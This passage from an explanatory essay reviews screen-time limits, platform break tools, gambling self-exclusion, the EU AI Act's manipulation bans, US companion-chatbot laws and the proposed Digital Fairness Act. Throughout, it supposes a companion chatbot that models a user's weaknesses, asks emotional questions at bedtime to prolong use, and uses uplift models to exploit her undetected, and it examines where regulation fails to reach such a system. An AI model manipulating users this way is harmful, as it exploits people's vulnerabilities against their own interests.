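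Setting a limit was optional, and 89% of the group did so. The group's social media use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group. The effect lasted throughout the 12 weeks, and people were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the researchers estimate that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes of participants' daily use, which would mean the limits removed a little under half of the excess.

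Participants consistently underestimated their future use, so they were only partly aware of the problem, like many of John's savers. This did them less harm than it did the savers, because a limit that is too loose carries no penalty. The benefits of the limits were also modest. People reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep, but the improvement in their overall well-being (0.04 standard deviations) could be due to chance.

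Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use each participant considered ideal. Without that guidance, the effect would probably have been smaller. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so common on social media.

After the set-up, the phone enforces the limit automatically. To get more of a user's time, a chatbot would have to persuade her today to raise tomorrow's limit, before she is tempted to exceed it. The limit doesn't restrict what the chatbot says in the time allowed, so someone who limits herself to half an hour may still follow bad financial advice in the first ten minutes.

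### Limits that platforms supply

Most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately, and operators have reasons not to strengthen these tools. TikTok introduced a default prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In the company's own tests, average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that state investigators obtained. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), which draws on a Kentucky lawsuit whose redactions had failed, reports that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and that a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

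The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the tool's design if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. If so, a tool as effective as the limits in the American trial would have led TikTok to reconsider the design. The company says the lawsuit quotes its employees misleadingly and uses outdated documents out of context.

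Instagram's equivalent, Take a Break, suggested that people stop after they had been scrolling for a while. Until 2024, teenagers had to switch it on themselves. At one point only 1.8% of them were using it, according to an internal document shown in court (Michigan Public, 2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, had announced that over 90% of the people who turned the feature on kept it (The Next Web, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*). Both figures can be true, but the second doesn't show how few people used the tool. If it had saved each user 20 minutes a day, with 1.8% of teenagers using it, average teenage use would have fallen by about 22 seconds a day.

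A former employee testified that his team had asked for the feature to be automatic for younger teenagers. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, quotes him as saying the request failed because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics covered how long and how often people used Meta's products. Meta made the feature the default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after launching it. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied in court that the company had stalled.

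In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger limits in settlements with nearly every US state and territory. Users under 18 will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and will be locked out of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. The California Attorney General's Office says only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta says it counts time on several accounts towards the same limit if it detects that they belong to one person. Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalised.

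These terms apply whether or not teenagers admit they have a problem, but they don't cover adults. Meta can still personalise a teenager's feed for two hours unless she turns personalisation off, and she can open another app when the two hours are up. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept similar terms, the limit will fall to one hour on each platform (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026). The benefit is still an assumption, because courts had yet to approve the terms when Meta announced them. An independent auditor will have access to the company's data (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), so it may become possible to measure the effect without relying on Meta's own account.

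### Excluding oneself from gambling

Self-exclusion is the strictest of the common commitment devices. In Britain, a free scheme called GAMSTOP lets people bar themselves from every licensed gambling website for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. A gambler has to decide only once, perhaps on the morning after a heavy loss, and the operators must then refuse his bets even if he changes his mind.

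Surveys generally find that people gamble less after excluding themselves, but this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. People tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, and it might have fallen from that peak anyway. They have also already decided to stop, so comparing them with gamblers who didn't sign up would not separate the effect of the scheme from the effect of that decision.

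GAMSTOP also has gaps. Unlicensed websites don't have to check the register, and some advertise themselves as casinos that aren't on GAMSTOP, using the scheme's name to reach the people it was meant to protect. Licensed firms can also make mistakes, as Paddy Power did when it sent a promotion to people who had excluded themselves.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two bans that could protect people from a system that models their weaknesses. Both have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

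One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. A regulator has to show that the technique materially distorted people's behaviour, or was meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The regulator also has to show that the technique led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

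The other ban covers exploiting a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator still has to show a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique.

These conditions are hard to meet for the user whose chatbot asks about her sister at bedtime. Her fondness for her sister doesn't come from her age, a disability or her social or economic situation, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't cover it. An 80-year-old with dementia would be much better protected, even if the system had measured the younger woman's weakness far more precisely. The ban on manipulative techniques isn't limited to those vulnerabilities, but twenty minutes of lost sleep is hardly significant harm. The Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over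 time, however, and twenty minutes on 300 nights a year adds up to 100 hours.

A regulator would also have to establish what she would have done otherwise, probably from the operator's records or its own experiment. Misleading statements are easier to prove. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The case was partly about the data that reached Cambridge Analytica, but the main issue was what Facebook had told people, not whether any advertisement had changed a vote. Meta said it would appeal.

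Without a list of the grounds of vulnerability, a ban on exploiting personal weaknesses might cover a bookshop that tells a customer about the third volume of a series because it knows she can't resist one. A list also lets companies know in advance which people they have to be careful with. But a system that learns from behaviour isn't limited to weaknesses in the listed categories.

It would be hard to measure how much the bans have helped, because they took effect across the EU on the same day and left no comparable group of Europeans without them.

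### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

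California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires operators to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Unlike New York's law, California's lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator themselves.

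The procedures for suicidal users may well save lives, but the notices are poorly suited to preventing manipulation, because in trials labels identifying AI did little to reduce persuasion. A reminder every three hours also comes too late for someone who stays twenty minutes longer than they intended.

New York's law comes close to describing the problem. It defines an AI companion partly as a system that remembers earlier conversations to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged, and that asks unprompted questions about emotions. The bedtime question about a sister fits this description fairly well. But the definition only determines which products need notices and safety procedures, so an operator that complies can keep asking the question.

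### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", whether or not they use AI. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but this one would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* adds that the proposal would let consumers switch off addictive features and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

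The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act. Besides age and disability, it includes credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement might count, and perhaps severe loneliness, but ordinary fondness for a sister probably wouldn't.

The rules on personalisation are narrower. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes them as safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising prohibits only the targeting of people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors and the use of especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The article omits a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the Commission's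 preferred option in its impact assessment. A separate article restricts harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, again only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that they belong to these groups.

Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out whether someone is vulnerable. This protects privacy, since requiring them to do so would make every shop build a psychological profile of its customers. But it also leaves a loophole for an operator that relies on an uplift model. Such a model can show that a message works on a particular woman at midnight without labelling her lonely or bereaved, so the operator can exploit her weakness without knowing what it is.

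The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and its rules would apply only a year after it became law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope and coherence and whether it can protect people effectively.
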